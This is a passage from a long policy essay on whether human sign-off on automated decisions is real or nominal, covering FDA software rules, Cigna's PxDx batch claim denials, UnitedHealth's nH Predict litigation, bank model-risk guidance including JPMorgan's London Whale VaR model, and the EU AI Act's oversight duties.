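None of this shows how many makers have changed their products to qualify for the exemption. Companies don't have to register exempt software with the FDA, so the agency has no complete list. Lawyers' complaints show what companies find inconvenient, but not how they responded. For example, BioWorld reported that the regulatory lawyer Brad Thompson thought the 2022 guidance went beyond the statute and restricted both developers and doctors.

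According to Akin Gump's *FDA Changes Direction in Final CDS Guidance*, the 2022 guidance exempted far fewer programs than the 2019 draft had. Researchers could test whether makers design for the exemption by comparing versions of the same programs from before and after the FDA's policy changes. If they do, programs that gave a single answer should have started giving lists after September 2022, and some of those lists should have shrunk after the policy changed again in January 2026. Researchers could then check usage logs to see whether doctors opened the explanations, and whether they chose the top item less often when the list was longer.

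The next rules may concern software that writes its own advice. The January guidance mentions AI only in passing, but the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI devices in August. The paper received hundreds of comments (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*), and the FDA plans to draft guidance over the coming year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). The Chamber's comments describe a proposed framework that would judge a device by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Under that framework, a maker could lower its product's apparent risk by having a doctor confirm each output, even if the doctor almost never changed one.

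## What happened when insurers needed a doctor to sign claim denials?

Laws in many US states require one of an insurer's doctors to review a claim before the insurer can refuse payment on medical grounds.

Health insurance generally covers only care that is medically necessary. This depends on the patient, so insurers employ doctors, called medical directors, to decide whether a blood test or another week in a nursing home was necessary. Regulators told ProPublica, a nonprofit news organisation, that they expect medical directors to examine the patient's records, check the insurer's policy and use their own expertise.

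Since 1999, California has allowed only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent to evaluate the clinical issues, to refuse a request for care as unnecessary. This is a duty rule, since the insurer gets no exemption in return for employing the doctor. Federal rules vary with the type of insurance. An employer's health plan must consult a health professional when a patient appeals against a denial based on medical judgement, but not before the first denial. In Medicare Advantage, where private insurers provide Medicare benefits to older and disabled people, a physician or other suitable professional must review a denial before the insurer issues it.

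### Fifty denials in ten seconds

In 2010 the insurer Cigna brought in Alan Muney, a former paediatrician, to help find savings. Refusing a claim could cost a few hundred dollars, because a nurse screened it and a medical director then reviewed it. For small claims, it was cheaper to pay. Muney's team built a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", which ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described in March 2023 from internal documents and interviews with former employees:

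1. Cigna listed the diagnoses for which it would pay for a particular test or treatment.
2. Software compared the diagnosis on each claim with the list.
3. If they didn't match, the software marked the claim for denial and sent it to a medical director.
4. The medical director signed the denials in batches, and patients received letters with the doctor's signature.

The doctors did not open patients' files, according to Muney and former Cigna doctors. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one of them said. The internal records showed more than 300,000 denials in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each, or about 100 hours of doctors' time in total. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in January and February. Even if she had spent 40 eight-hour days on nothing else, she would have had less than ten seconds for each claim.

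Cigna also sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how quickly they had cleared these cases. A former official who helped conceive the method said that some executives had thought it might be in a "legal gray zone", but that Cigna's lawyers approved it.

One of the patients was Nick van Terheyden, himself a doctor, whose physician suspected a vitamin D deficiency. A blood test confirmed it, but Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill. When van Terheyden appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer ruled that it had been necessary, and Cigna paid. The second doctor seems to have looked at the records and still reached the wrong answer, so a longer first review might not have helped van Terheyden.

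### Cigna's account

Cigna replied in *The Facts about Cigna Healthcare's Claims Review Process* that PxDx covered only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, such as chemical peels and vitamin D tests, and that nobody went without care because the check took place after treatment. It said that it paid 94% of these claims automatically and that the denials made up less than 1% of all its claims. A doctor's office could resubmit a denied claim with a corrected diagnosis code. Cigna (2023) added in a press release that most patients faced no extra cost, because providers in its network should not bill them for a service denied this way.

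These figures are compatible with ProPublica's. If 300,000 denials were 6% of the claims that PxDx checked, the software checked about five million claims in those two months and approved 4.7 million. So the system may mostly speed up payment, as Cigna says, even if doctors signed a huge number of denials unread, as its critics say.

Cigna says that its medical directors "review the claims where codes don't match", but Muney told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviewed them. In its answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) admitted using PxDx to determine whether some services were medically necessary, but denied the paragraph containing the 1.2-second figure. It also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". Software that compares two codes and marks mismatches is an algorithm in the ordinary sense, but calling it one doesn't show whether a doctor made the decision.

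RACmonitor's *ProPublica Report on Bulk Medical Claim Denials Misses the Mark* defends the batch signature by comparing it to a chief executive's signature on a pay cheque. Nobody expects the chief executive to check each employee's pay, because the payroll system calculates it. The comparison works for a chemical peel billed under the wrong code, where a doctor would have little to add, but less well for van Terheyden's blood test. A payroll system has all the facts it needs to calculate pay, but two former Cigna doctors said the claims they received lacked even basic information about the patient.

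### Unread approvals became unread denials

In 2014, Cigna proposed adding a nerve test to the PxDx list. According to an internal presentation, the company was paying for every such test "without review", which shows what it would have done without the system. Adding the test would produce more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or $135 per denial. Cigna went ahead, although it acknowledged in the presentation that patients would be unhappy and might have to pay more themselves.

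If each denial had gone through the usual process at a cost of, say, $200, Cigna would have spent about $3.6 million to save $2.4 million. The doctor's reading time is only a small part of that cost, since ten minutes at an assumed $150 an hour comes to $25. Somebody would also have to obtain the patient's records first. If Cigna hadn't denied these small claims in 1.2 seconds each, it would probably have paid them without review.

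The rule requiring a doctor to sign denials used to protect patients because each denial took work, which made small claims too expensive to refuse. That protection disappeared once one doctor could sign thousands of denials in a day, although the law had not changed.

This makes it hard to blame the rule for the denials. Without it, Cigna could have let the software refuse the claims by itself and saved the 100 hours. Cigna says Medicare already does something similar, refusing claims with unsuitable diagnosis codes without letting the physician discuss them with a colleague. ProPublica's reporters counter that Medicare's automatic system catches wrongly coded claims but doesn't reject claims on medical grounds.

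The law and Cigna's promises to its customers help explain why the company had doctors sign denials at all. Saving money explains why the doctors had so little to do. Muney said that having them check each denial by hand would have been an "administrative hassle" and required many more medical directors.

Some patients could still have gained from cheaper denials. Muney argued that refusing unnecessary care lowers costs for everyone, and Cigna said the savings went to its clients, such as employers, who could use them to hold down premiums. But even a useful rule about unnecessary tests would wrongly deny some patients' claims, which is why the law requires a doctor to review denials.

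### Holding staff to a forecast

The allegations against UnitedHealth concern reviewers who may have had enough information but too little freedom. Its subsidiary naviHealth used software called nH Predict to estimate how long a patient would need care in a nursing facility after leaving hospital. Wendell Potter, a former Cigna executive who now campaigns against the insurance industry's practices, explains in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (2026) that the software compares each new patient with a database of about six million others.

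In 2022, Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, fractured his leg and ankle. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family paid for nearly a year more, until he died. In a lawsuit with his estate as lead plaintiff, the plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors' judgement.

The strongest published evidence about the staff comes from internal documents obtained by the news site STAT and summarised by Potter. According to the documents, the 2023 target was to keep patients' stays within 1% of the software's forecast, and staff who missed it risked discipline. For a 20-day forecast, 1% is less than five hours. If managers applied the target to each patient, a coordinator had almost no room to respond to a slow recovery. If they applied it to the average across many patients, she could let one stay longer only if others left sooner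 than forecast, either because they recovered quickly or because she sent them home early.

UnitedHealth rejects the central allegation, calling the idea that nH Predict makes coverage decisions a "faulty premise", according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026). The court has not decided who is right. Its order cites a 2024 report by Senate staff, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. This finding doesn't show that the additional denials were wrong or that the software caused the increase, since UnitedHealth could have changed its policies at the same time.

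If the allegations are true, giving these reviewers more time would achieve little because they lack the authority for meaningful review. A coordinator could spend an hour with a patient, conclude that he needed another week, and still have to justify missing her target.

### The lawsuits rest on promises of a doctor

In the UnitedHealth case, federal Medicare law displaced several of the claims under state law, but the breach of contract claims survived because UnitedHealth's documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The patients can therefore sue over a broken promise even where they can't sue under a state law on claims handling. An insurer might respond by removing such promises from its documents. The federal requirement for professional review would remain, but future patients could lose this way of enforcing it themselves.

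The March 2026 order also gives the patients evidence that could show why reviewers behaved as they did. UnitedHealth must hand over documents about coordinators' pay and performance, its AI review board's oversight of nH Predict, and the savings it expected from buying naviHealth. The records go back to 2017, so lawyers can compare how staff worked before and after the software was introduced. The court refused to make UnitedHealth disclose the source code.

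The case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027, and the patients have until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to let them represent a larger group (Elkins, 2026, *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*). UnitedHealth wants to add a "filed-rate" defence, which can bar lawsuits that challenge rates approved by a regulator. The patients object that UnitedHealth asked more than a year after the deadline (*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion*, 2026). Humana, which also used nH Predict, faces a similar case.

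The ruling in the main Cigna case addresses nominal review more clearly. Cigna had promised that a medical director would make the decision, and argued that it kept this promise because doctors used PxDx to deny the claims. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) rejected this reading. Judge Dale Drozd wrote that the promise could not mean letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He applied the same reasoning to California's law and added that doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on a claim could not even be overseeing the software.

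This was a ruling on whether the lawsuit could continue, so the judge had to assume that the patients' account was true. It didn't establish that Cigna's doctors spent 1.2 seconds per claim, or that Cigna broke the law. The judge also dismissed the claims for the benefits themselves, because the patients had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment.

Three of the six patients, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, after whom the case is named, could not challenge PxDx. Cigna's medical officer stated that the company sends a special letter after a PxDx denial and had sent none to these three, and they had no evidence to the contrary. A patient may therefore know that an insurer denied her claim without knowing whether she has grounds to complain about the review.

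California's requirement for a doctor also helped the lawsuit survive Cigna's argument that federal law barred it. ERISA, the federal law on employee benefits, overrides many state laws that affect employers' health plans, but not laws that regulate insurance. Drozd held that California's rule regulates insurance because it stops people from buying cheaper policies that let a machine decide claims. He also thought insurers are more likely to pay claims if a professional has to review them. The nerve test example supports that view, but only if the review takes work.

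By August 2026, two named patients remained in the case, and Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation* (2026). The two sides proposed that the patients apply on 29 October to represent a larger group, and that arguments on that question continue until March 2027. They are coordinating witness interviews with another PxDx case in Connecticut. Cigna maintains that the lawsuits are based on a misunderstanding of PxDx, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna says 4th lawsuit still shows no evidence of improper claim denials*.

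### Few patients appeal

Insurers could deny claims cheaply at first and leave the real review to appeals. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive who did not work on PxDx, told ProPublica that the economic reasoning was to deny everything and see "which ones come back on appeal". Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PxDx denial.

In the cost model, a wrong denial costs the insurer more only if the patient appeals. Suppose each nerve-test denial saves Cigna $135, an appeal costs $300 to handle, and every appeal succeeds. If patients appeal 5% of denials, the average denial still saves about $113. The appeal rate would have to reach 31% before denials stopped saving money. A patient might reasonably decide that a $135 bill isn't worth several months of letters.

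Appeal rates vary widely between types of insurance. Rogin reported on PBS News Hour that people appealed only about 0.2% of more than 49 million denials in 2021, according to federal data. In Medicare Advantage, according to Potter, patients appealed about 12% of the 3.2 million denials of advance approval in 2023. The 0.2% figure also appears in the UnitedHealth lawsuit, where it may describe insurance denials generally rather than those involving nH Predict.

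The widely repeated claim that nH Predict has a "90% error rate" comes from the lawsuit's allegation that patients who appealed won about 90% of the time. But people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, and they may win by supplying records that the first reviewer didn't have. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how often unchallenged denials were wrong.

Of the 12% of Medicare Advantage denials that were appealed, insurers or outside reviewers overturned more than 80%. That means at least 9.6% of all denials were reversed (0.12 × 0.8) and at most 2.4% were upheld on appeal. Nobody took a second look at the other 88%, so the share of all denials that would have failed a careful review could be anywhere between about 10% and 98%. An insurer or regulator could narrow the range by having independent doctors review a random sample of denials, including those that patients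 didn't appeal.

### What newer laws ask of the doctor

Most of the newer rules specify in more detail what the doctor has to do. California's SB 1120, one of them, also covers software "tools" in general, so an insurer can't avoid the law by arguing that its product isn't AI or an algorithm.

| Rule | In force | What it adds to a signature |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage rules | 2024 | The insurer must consider the individual patient's circumstances. Guidance says that a predicted length of stay can't be the only reason to end care. |
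| California, SB 1120 | January 2025 | Software can't deny care as unnecessary. A doctor or other competent professional must consider the patient's history and the treating provider's recommendation. |
| Texas, SB 815 | September 2025 | An automated system can't make a denial, even in part. The state can inspect how insurers use such systems. |
| Arizona, HB 2175 | July 2026 | A medical director must review each medical denial individually, use independent judgement and not rely only on someone else's recommendation. |

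Batch signing would be hard to defend under the California and Arizona laws if a log showed that the doctor never opened the patient's history. But neither law sets a minimum review time, so an insurer could display a short summary of the history beside the "deny" button and give the doctor fifteen seconds to read it.

The Medicare Advantage guidance addresses the nH Predict allegations more directly, because under it a forecast of 20 days can't by itself justify stopping payment on day 20. But a coordinator with a target to meet could still look for a second reason to stop payment that day. Rules about pay and performance targets would address that pressure better than another instruction to consider the patient.

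State laws also leave a large gap. Many big employers pay their workers' medical bills themselves and hire an insurer only to run the plan. ERISA generally keeps state insurance laws from applying to those plans, so workers may have to rely on the plan's own terms about medical directors.

It is too early to tell whether these laws have led to longer reviews or fewer denials. None of the four requires insurers to publish how long a doctor spends on a case, and outsiders learned of Cigna's 1.2 seconds only because reporters obtained internal records. Since March 2026, a separate federal rule has required Medicare Advantage insurers to publish how often they deny requests for advance approval and how long they take to answer. The response times won't show how long doctors spend on reviews, because a request may wait days for a review that takes seconds. The denial figures will be more useful.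 Potter's numbers imply a denial rate of about 6.4% in 2023, the year before the new Medicare Advantage rules, though insurers can also change that rate by changing which services need approval.

Medicare itself is now testing a similar arrangement. Its WISeR pilot (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) began in six states in January 2026. Private companies use AI to help check whether traditional Medicare should pay for certain services, including some knee operations and nerve stimulators. A licensed clinician must make any decision to refuse payment. The companies receive a share of the money Medicare saves, adjusted for the quality of their work, so they gain from denials. They also pay for the clinicians who are supposed to prevent wrongful denials.

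WISeR could also support Green's view that human oversight makes automation easier to introduce. Traditional Medicare carried out fewer than 400,000 advance reviews in 2023, compared with nearly 50 million in Medicare Advantage, according to Potter. The pilot extends these reviews to services that traditional Medicare previously paid for without them. If officials would not have let AI companies do this without a clinician approving each denial, the requirement has made additional denials possible. It may also prevent wrong denials, depending on how much time the companies give their clinicians.

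## Has bank guidance on model risk produced real challenge or paperwork?

Banking supervisors expect a bank to have people check the model that produces decisions, rather than sign each decision. If someone at the translator's bank had noticed that its software matched debts to people by address alone, the bank could have corrected the software and spared every later applicant the same mistake.

The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) defines a model as a quantitative method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn data into estimates. Banks use models to decide whom to lend to, value investments and work out how much capital they need to absorb losses. Model risk is the potential for harm when someone bases a decision on a wrong or misused output. For example, a credit model may contain a mistake, or a bank may apply a sound model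 built on the records of salaried employees to self-employed translators.

Validation means checking that a model performs as it should. Validators examine the model's design and the evidence behind it, monitor the model in use, and compare its forecasts with what later happened. If a model predicted that 2% of borrowers would default and 5% did, the validators should find out why.

Validation costs far less than reviewing every decision. Suppose a validator at the hypothetical lender spends 400 hours, at $120 an hour, finding and fixing a fault that causes 500 of the software's 1,250 yearly errors. Careful review of all 100,000 files would correct twice as many errors, but at about twenty times the cost. At $200 per error, the $48,000 fix would save the lender $100,000 in the first year, so the lender would have reason to pay for it even without a rule. But validation can't fully replace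 the review of individual cases, because a validator looks at how a model performs across thousands of people and may never see that a debt in one person's file belongs to somebody else.

### What the 2011 guidance asked for

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on model risk, usually known as SR 11-7. It showed banks what examiners expected to find, though it was not law.

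The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) had effective challenge as its guiding principle, meaning critical review of a model by informed people with the incentive, competence and influence to get it changed. It said that validators should generally not be people who built the model, used it or had a stake in whether it was approved, and that the bank could tie their pay to the quality of their reviews. They needed technical skill and were expected to know the business that used the model. They also needed explicit authority to challenge its developers, and a manager with enough standing to make sure that the bank fixed the problems they found.

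Most of the oversight rules covered so far address a reviewer's authority and training, but not what the reviewer gains or loses by disagreeing. The American regulators also said that supervisors should judge validators' independence by "actions and outcomes", and that a bank could demonstrate the validators' influence by citing cases in which validation had changed a model. However, a short list of changes is as ambiguous as a low override rate, because a bank with good models will have fewer to change.

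The regulators also made good use of overrides by expecting banks to find out why staff depart from a model and to track how those decisions turn out. If staff often override the model, or consistently improve on it, the model probably needs revising. The loan officer who reversed the translator's refusal could therefore have helped applicants whose files she never saw, by contributing to a revision of the model.

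Other parts of the guidance were easier to satisfy on paper. Banks were to keep an inventory of their models, review each one at least once a year, and document it in enough detail for someone unfamiliar with it to understand how it works. An examiner can confirm that this paperwork exists more easily than judge how much care went into it.

### How JPMorgan halved its reported risk

Less than a year later, JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, had to validate a model that its own traders badly wanted. A London team in the bank's Chief Investment Office traded credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to default. The team's positions grew so large that other traders called the man behind them the London Whale. In 2012 the bank lost $6.2 billion on those positions. The Los Angeles Times (2013) reported that Senate investigators concluded that executives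 had failed to catch the high-risk bets despite many warning signs, and that the bank had tried to hide the losses.

The bank limited the office's risk with a measure called value at risk, or VaR. A one-day VaR of $100 million at the 95% level means the bank expects to lose more than $100 million on about one trading day in twenty. In January 2012 the office exceeded its VaR limit. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) reports that managers asked for a temporary increase in the limit and pointed out that a new VaR model, due for approval within days, would cut VaR by 44%. The bank's Model Review Group approved the model at the end of the month. The office's VaR immediately fell from $132 million to $66 million, which ended the breach and gave the traders room to take more risk.

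The reviewers knew the new model had weaknesses when they approved it. JPMorgan's task force reported in January 2013 that the model ran on spreadsheets, into which staff copied data by hand. The Model Review Group wanted the office to automate this, but approved the model before the office had done so and after only limited tests against past results. The task force found some evidence that the reviewers hurried because of pressure from the office, and that they may have been more willing to overlook flaws as a result.

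The spreadsheets also contained an error that the reviewers missed. The formula for measuring how far a rate had moved divided the change by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average, so the model recorded a rise from 100 to 104 as about 2% instead of 4%. The task force thought this had lowered the VaR but could not tell by how much. In May the bank went back to the old model and corrected the office's published average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

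Thorough testing against past results should have exposed a VaR that was half the correct size. If daily profits and losses followed a bell curve, losses would exceed such a VaR on about 51 of 250 trading days, instead of the normal 12 or 13.

Another risk gauge projected in February 2012 that the trades could lose $6.3 billion, and a key risk manager dismissed this as "garbage", according to ABI's *Senate Panel Says JPMorgan Misled Regulators and Investors Ignored Risks*. He may have had his reasons, since later losses don't prove that the model was right. But the bank had accepted a flawed figure that suited the traders and rejected this alarming one. The Federal Reserve and OCC had warned in 2011 that people who use a model are less likely to challenge a result that gives them an advantage.

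### Was the guidance to blame?

The validation requirement probably did not create the pressure to switch models. Without it, the office could have adopted the new model without asking. Once the traders needed approval, they had a strong reason to want it fast because they had broken a limit.

Capital rules gave them a second reason, because a bank that reports a lower risk figure may need less capital, whether or not the figure is accurate. Risk.net's *JP Morgan manipulated VAR and CRM models at London whale unit* describes both measures as central to efforts to free up the traders and reduce capital. Regulation therefore encouraged a bad model, but through the capital rules rather than the guidance on validation.

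Of the two explanations that don't depend on regulation, economizing fits better than inability, because the bank's reviewers had noticed that an important model was running on spreadsheets.

JPMorgan's shareholders had good reason to want accurate figures, since the loss was nearly seven times the roughly $920 million in penalties that four regulators announced in September 2013. Under the cost model, a firm with so much at stake should choose meaningful review, but the model treats the firm as one decision-maker. At JPMorgan, the traders wanted relief that month and the shareholders paid for it later. A firm's interest in good review has to reach the individual reviewer through pay, promotion or a boss who will back the reviewer against a profitable business. The 2011 guidance asked for good incentives for validators, but these are hardest to maintain when that business is in a hurry.

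The Senate investigators also criticised the OCC, an outside supervisor that had helped write the guidance, for failing to discover and properly investigate the trades.

### What supervisors and researchers have found elsewhere

The London Whale became famous because validation failed. The public seldom hears about the dangerous models that validators stop, so scandals can't show how often banks' reviews are nominal.

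The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, issued its own model risk principles, SS1/23, in 2023. In October 2025 it discussed AI models with 21 firms, according to the Bank of England's *The PRA holds model risk management roundtable on artificial intelligence* (2025). The slides from the meeting, the Bank of England's *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025), list problems the PRA had seen in firms' practice.

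Some firms had not followed their own policies. For example, a firm's policy might rate every AI model as at least medium complexity, while its inventory listed its AI models as low. Complexity helps determine how closely a firm examines a model, so the wrong rating can mean a lighter review. The mismatch could be a clerical mistake, but it would also be expected if the firm wrote its policy for the supervisor and then ignored it.

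The PRA also thought firms monitored AI models too rarely. If a model adjusts itself to new data, checks every six months may not be enough to show whether it still performs as expected. Firms could check more often, so it is plausible that they check rarely to save resources.

Even validators who try to challenge a complex model may struggle. To understand such models, banks often use software that estimates how much each input contributed to a prediction. The PRA warned that these tools assume the inputs are unrelated, which is rarely true. Income, rent and postcode are often correlated, so a tool might rank postcode as unimportant when the model relies on it heavily. A diligent validator could then approve a credit model because of a misleading chart. The PRA added that firms often test models on clean data and then use them in much messier conditions.

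The slides don't include the number of firms with each problem, so we can't use them to estimate how common nominal validation is. There are also signs that SS1/23 had some effect. Risk.net's *New BoE rules could force banks to cull multiplying models* reports experts' warnings that validation teams would have much more work and that banks might have to use fewer models. A bank that merely signed forms would have little reason to give up a model. But the extra work, which came partly from a broad definition of a model, could leave validators with less time for each one.

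Academic studies of bank models offer more systematic evidence, though they don't observe validators at work. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) used German loan data and found that banks systematically understated risk when they could calculate their capital requirements with their own models. Banks with more to gain understated it more. *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018) compared American banks' risk estimates for loans they shared, and found that banks with less capital, which benefited most from low estimates, reported less risk.

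Banks are supposed to validate such models, and regulators have to approve them, yet neither check removed the bias. So it seems that challenge is often weak when a wrong answer benefits the bank, or at least the people running the model, and that JPMorgan's mistake was an extreme case. This doesn't show that all validation is paperwork, because the understatement might have been larger without it. These studies also provide little evidence about models whose errors would only cost the bank money.

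### The April 2026 replacement

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced the 2011 guidance with a much shorter text, known as SR 26-2 or OCC Bulletin 2026-13. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* keeps effective challenge but changes much of the guidance around it.

| | 2011 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model risk | Adverse consequences, such as financial loss, poor decisions or damage to the bank's reputation | "Adverse financial consequences" |
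| What effective challenge needs | Incentives, competence and influence | Expertise, sufficient independence, standing and influence |
| Review of each model | At least once a year | As often as suits the model |
| Staff overrides | Evaluate the reasons and track the results | Not mentioned |
| Use before validation | If validation isn't feasible, for instance because data are scarce, with other controls | In some circumstances, such as an urgent business need, with other controls |

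The agencies expect the new guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may also matter to smaller banks with many complex models. It sets no enforceable standards, and examiners will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if the bank breaks the law, or if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices.

That promise was not entirely new. In 2021 the agencies adopted rules under which examiners don't criticise a bank simply for failing to follow guidance, and the new text refers to those rules. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin announcing the change, also mentions a 2025 clarification that some community banks did not have to validate models every year.

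Supporters of the new guidance can argue that less prescription will produce better challenge. Suppose a bank has 1,000 models and 20,000 hours of validators' time a year. If it divides the time equally, each model gets 20 hours. If only 50 could do serious damage, the bank could give the other 950 five hours each and have 305 hours for each of the 50. The guidance explicitly allows this, whereas reviewing every model annually could have kept validators busy with unnecessary documents.

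On the opposite reading, managers will find it easier to put off or overrule validators once examiners stop insisting on the details. A validator could previously tell an impatient trader that regulators expected certain tests, but the trader can now reply that they don't, or that the business need is urgent. JPMorgan's traders might well have claimed an urgent need in January 2012, when they had breached a VaR limit. The 2026 text also omits the earlier warning that users rarely challenge results that favour them, and says instead that constructive engagement with users improves models.

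Both effects could occur in the same bank. Managers who fear losing money on a large loan portfolio would probably use the freedom to examine it more closely, and might neglect models whose errors cost the bank little. A researcher could look for this by comparing the hours validators spend on different kinds of model, and how often they get one changed, before and after April 2026. Banks below $30 billion would be a useful but imperfect comparison, because that threshold is only a rough guide.

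Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that in October the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged regulators to drop recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks. Her argument was about AI risks in general, not just validation.

### AI outside the guidance

The new guidance doesn't cover generative AI or agentic AI (software that carries out tasks with some independence). The agencies called these systems too new and fast-changing, and left each bank to decide how to control them. They also planned to issue a request for information "in the near future", seeking comments from banks and others on model risk and banks' use of AI.

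Since then, examiners have been asking banks directly about their use of AI. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) relays a Reuters report from June that these questions had become part of routine examinations. In October, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) cited six people who said that regulators were increasing efforts to contain the risks. State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks, and their umbrella group has given them a set of questions and risk tiers (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*).

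Opinions differ on whether this is enough. Stanley (2026) argues in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* that banks still have to manage the risks of the systems left out. Patrick Harker (2026), a former president of the Philadelphia Federal Reserve, writes in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have usable tools. Pape (2026) reports in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that a group of state attorneys general wants Congress to take the opposite approach to the federal agencies.

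On 4 November the OCC (2026) published a framework to help its examiners assess generative and agentic systems, which it calls "Super Intelligence" after a recent executive order. The framework distinguishes a person who approves an output before the bank uses it from one who monitors the system. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the person monitoring the system should have the authority and "practical ability" to intervene. The law firm adds that the framework creates no enforceable requirements for banks.

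The OCC's framework could still slightly encourage nominal review. It lets banks classify a system's risk partly by the degree of human oversight, and it suggests stronger controls and more independent validation for riskier uses. A bank could therefore require a person to approve every output, put the system in a lower tier and test it less. If that person simply approves everything, the bank will have weakened its validation without gaining any real oversight. A careful examiner would look for this, since the OCC also tells examiners to consider what happens if the system fails.

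Validation may not keep up with generative and agentic AI. At meetings with the Bank of England in late 2025, several participants from banks and insurers said their usual approach to validation would not be sustainable as these systems spread (Bank of England, 2026). That approach depends on understanding how a model turns inputs into outputs, which is no longer practical for the most complex systems. Participants also questioned whether a person can stay in the loop when software acts by itself. Several wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on what the whole system can do.

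Firms have an interest in saying this, because they want to introduce AI faster. But their complaint also suggests that validation involves more than signing off. The same participants said that cautious risk staff may be delaying AI projects, which would be unlikely if those staff approved everything. They gave as possible reasons a shortage of people who understand AI and a wish to show supervisors comprehensive evidence of compliance. Delays caused by the shortage may reflect real checking or an unavoidable queue, while delays caused by the wish to show compliance could simply mean more documents.

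The alternative they proposed could make challenge stronger. Someone who can't explain a language model can still plant false debt entries in loan applications and count how many refusals result. The bank has to decide in advance which failures matter and how many it will accept. If a bank stops trying to understand its models without adding such tests, it removes a check and doesn't replace it.

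### Errors that cost the bank little

The guidance gives banks the most reason to challenge a model when they would lose money from its errors. A bank that lends $8,000 to each of six people who never repay loses $48,000, as much as the hypothetical validator's 400 hours cost. But if the bank loses only $50 in profit on each wrong refusal, preventing 500 of them a year saves it $25,000, and the validator's work takes almost two years to pay for itself. If each wrong refusal costs the applicant $2,000, preventing those 500 would save applicants $1 million in the first year.

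Comparing forecasts with outcomes also favours the bank. It will reveal many loans that the bank should have refused but very few that it should have made, because refused applicants never get the chance to repay. The bank could approve some of these applicants as a test, but it would have to accept extra defaults in return for information that mostly benefits other people.

The 2026 definition may widen this gap. The Federal Reserve now defines model risk by its financial consequences, and the guidance doesn't cover harm to customers. The 2011 text didn't prioritize customers either, but it included damage to the bank's reputation, which unfair refusals can cause. The Federal Reserve announced in June 2025 that its examiners would no longer consider reputational risk. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models, which had an appendix on legal compliance as well as the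 bank's safety.

Lenders still have to obey consumer law, and examiners can still act on violations. A lender can break the law by using a model that discriminates by race or sex, regardless of how much the bank earns. But a model that harms people by confusing two tenants of the same flat may not discriminate against anyone. Bank supervisors paid little attention to that kind of harm before the robo-signing scandal.

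## Can the rules be written so that real review pays?

Nominal review saves the hypothetical lender $783,000 a year compared with meaningful review. To get real review, lawmakers have to shrink that saving or outweigh it. Bigger fines and stricter liability are the obvious tools, and lawmakers and researchers have also proposed describing good review in more detail, protecting the reviewer's job, testing reviewers, and no longer rewarding firms for having a reviewer.

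### Spelling out what a reviewer needs

The EU's AI Act describes good oversight in more detail than most laws. Under Article 14, the maker of a high-risk system must enable overseers to understand it, override it and "remain aware" of automation bias. Article 26 requires the firm using the system to choose competent overseers and give them training, authority and support. The firm must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. When software identifies someone at a distance, for example from camera footage, two people must normally confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it.

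These duties were due to start in August 2026, but members of the European Parliament approved a postponement by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026). The new deadlines have been in force since July, according to Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026). The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit checks, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

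Listing the qualities a reviewer must have does little to make nominal review more expensive. The lender's ten-second reviews take 278 hours a year, so one part-time employee can do them all. Meaningful review would take about 16,700 hours a year, or roughly ten full-time employees. If the law required each reviewer to take a $1,000 training course, it would add $1,000 to the cost of nominal review and about $10,000 to the cost of meaningful review.

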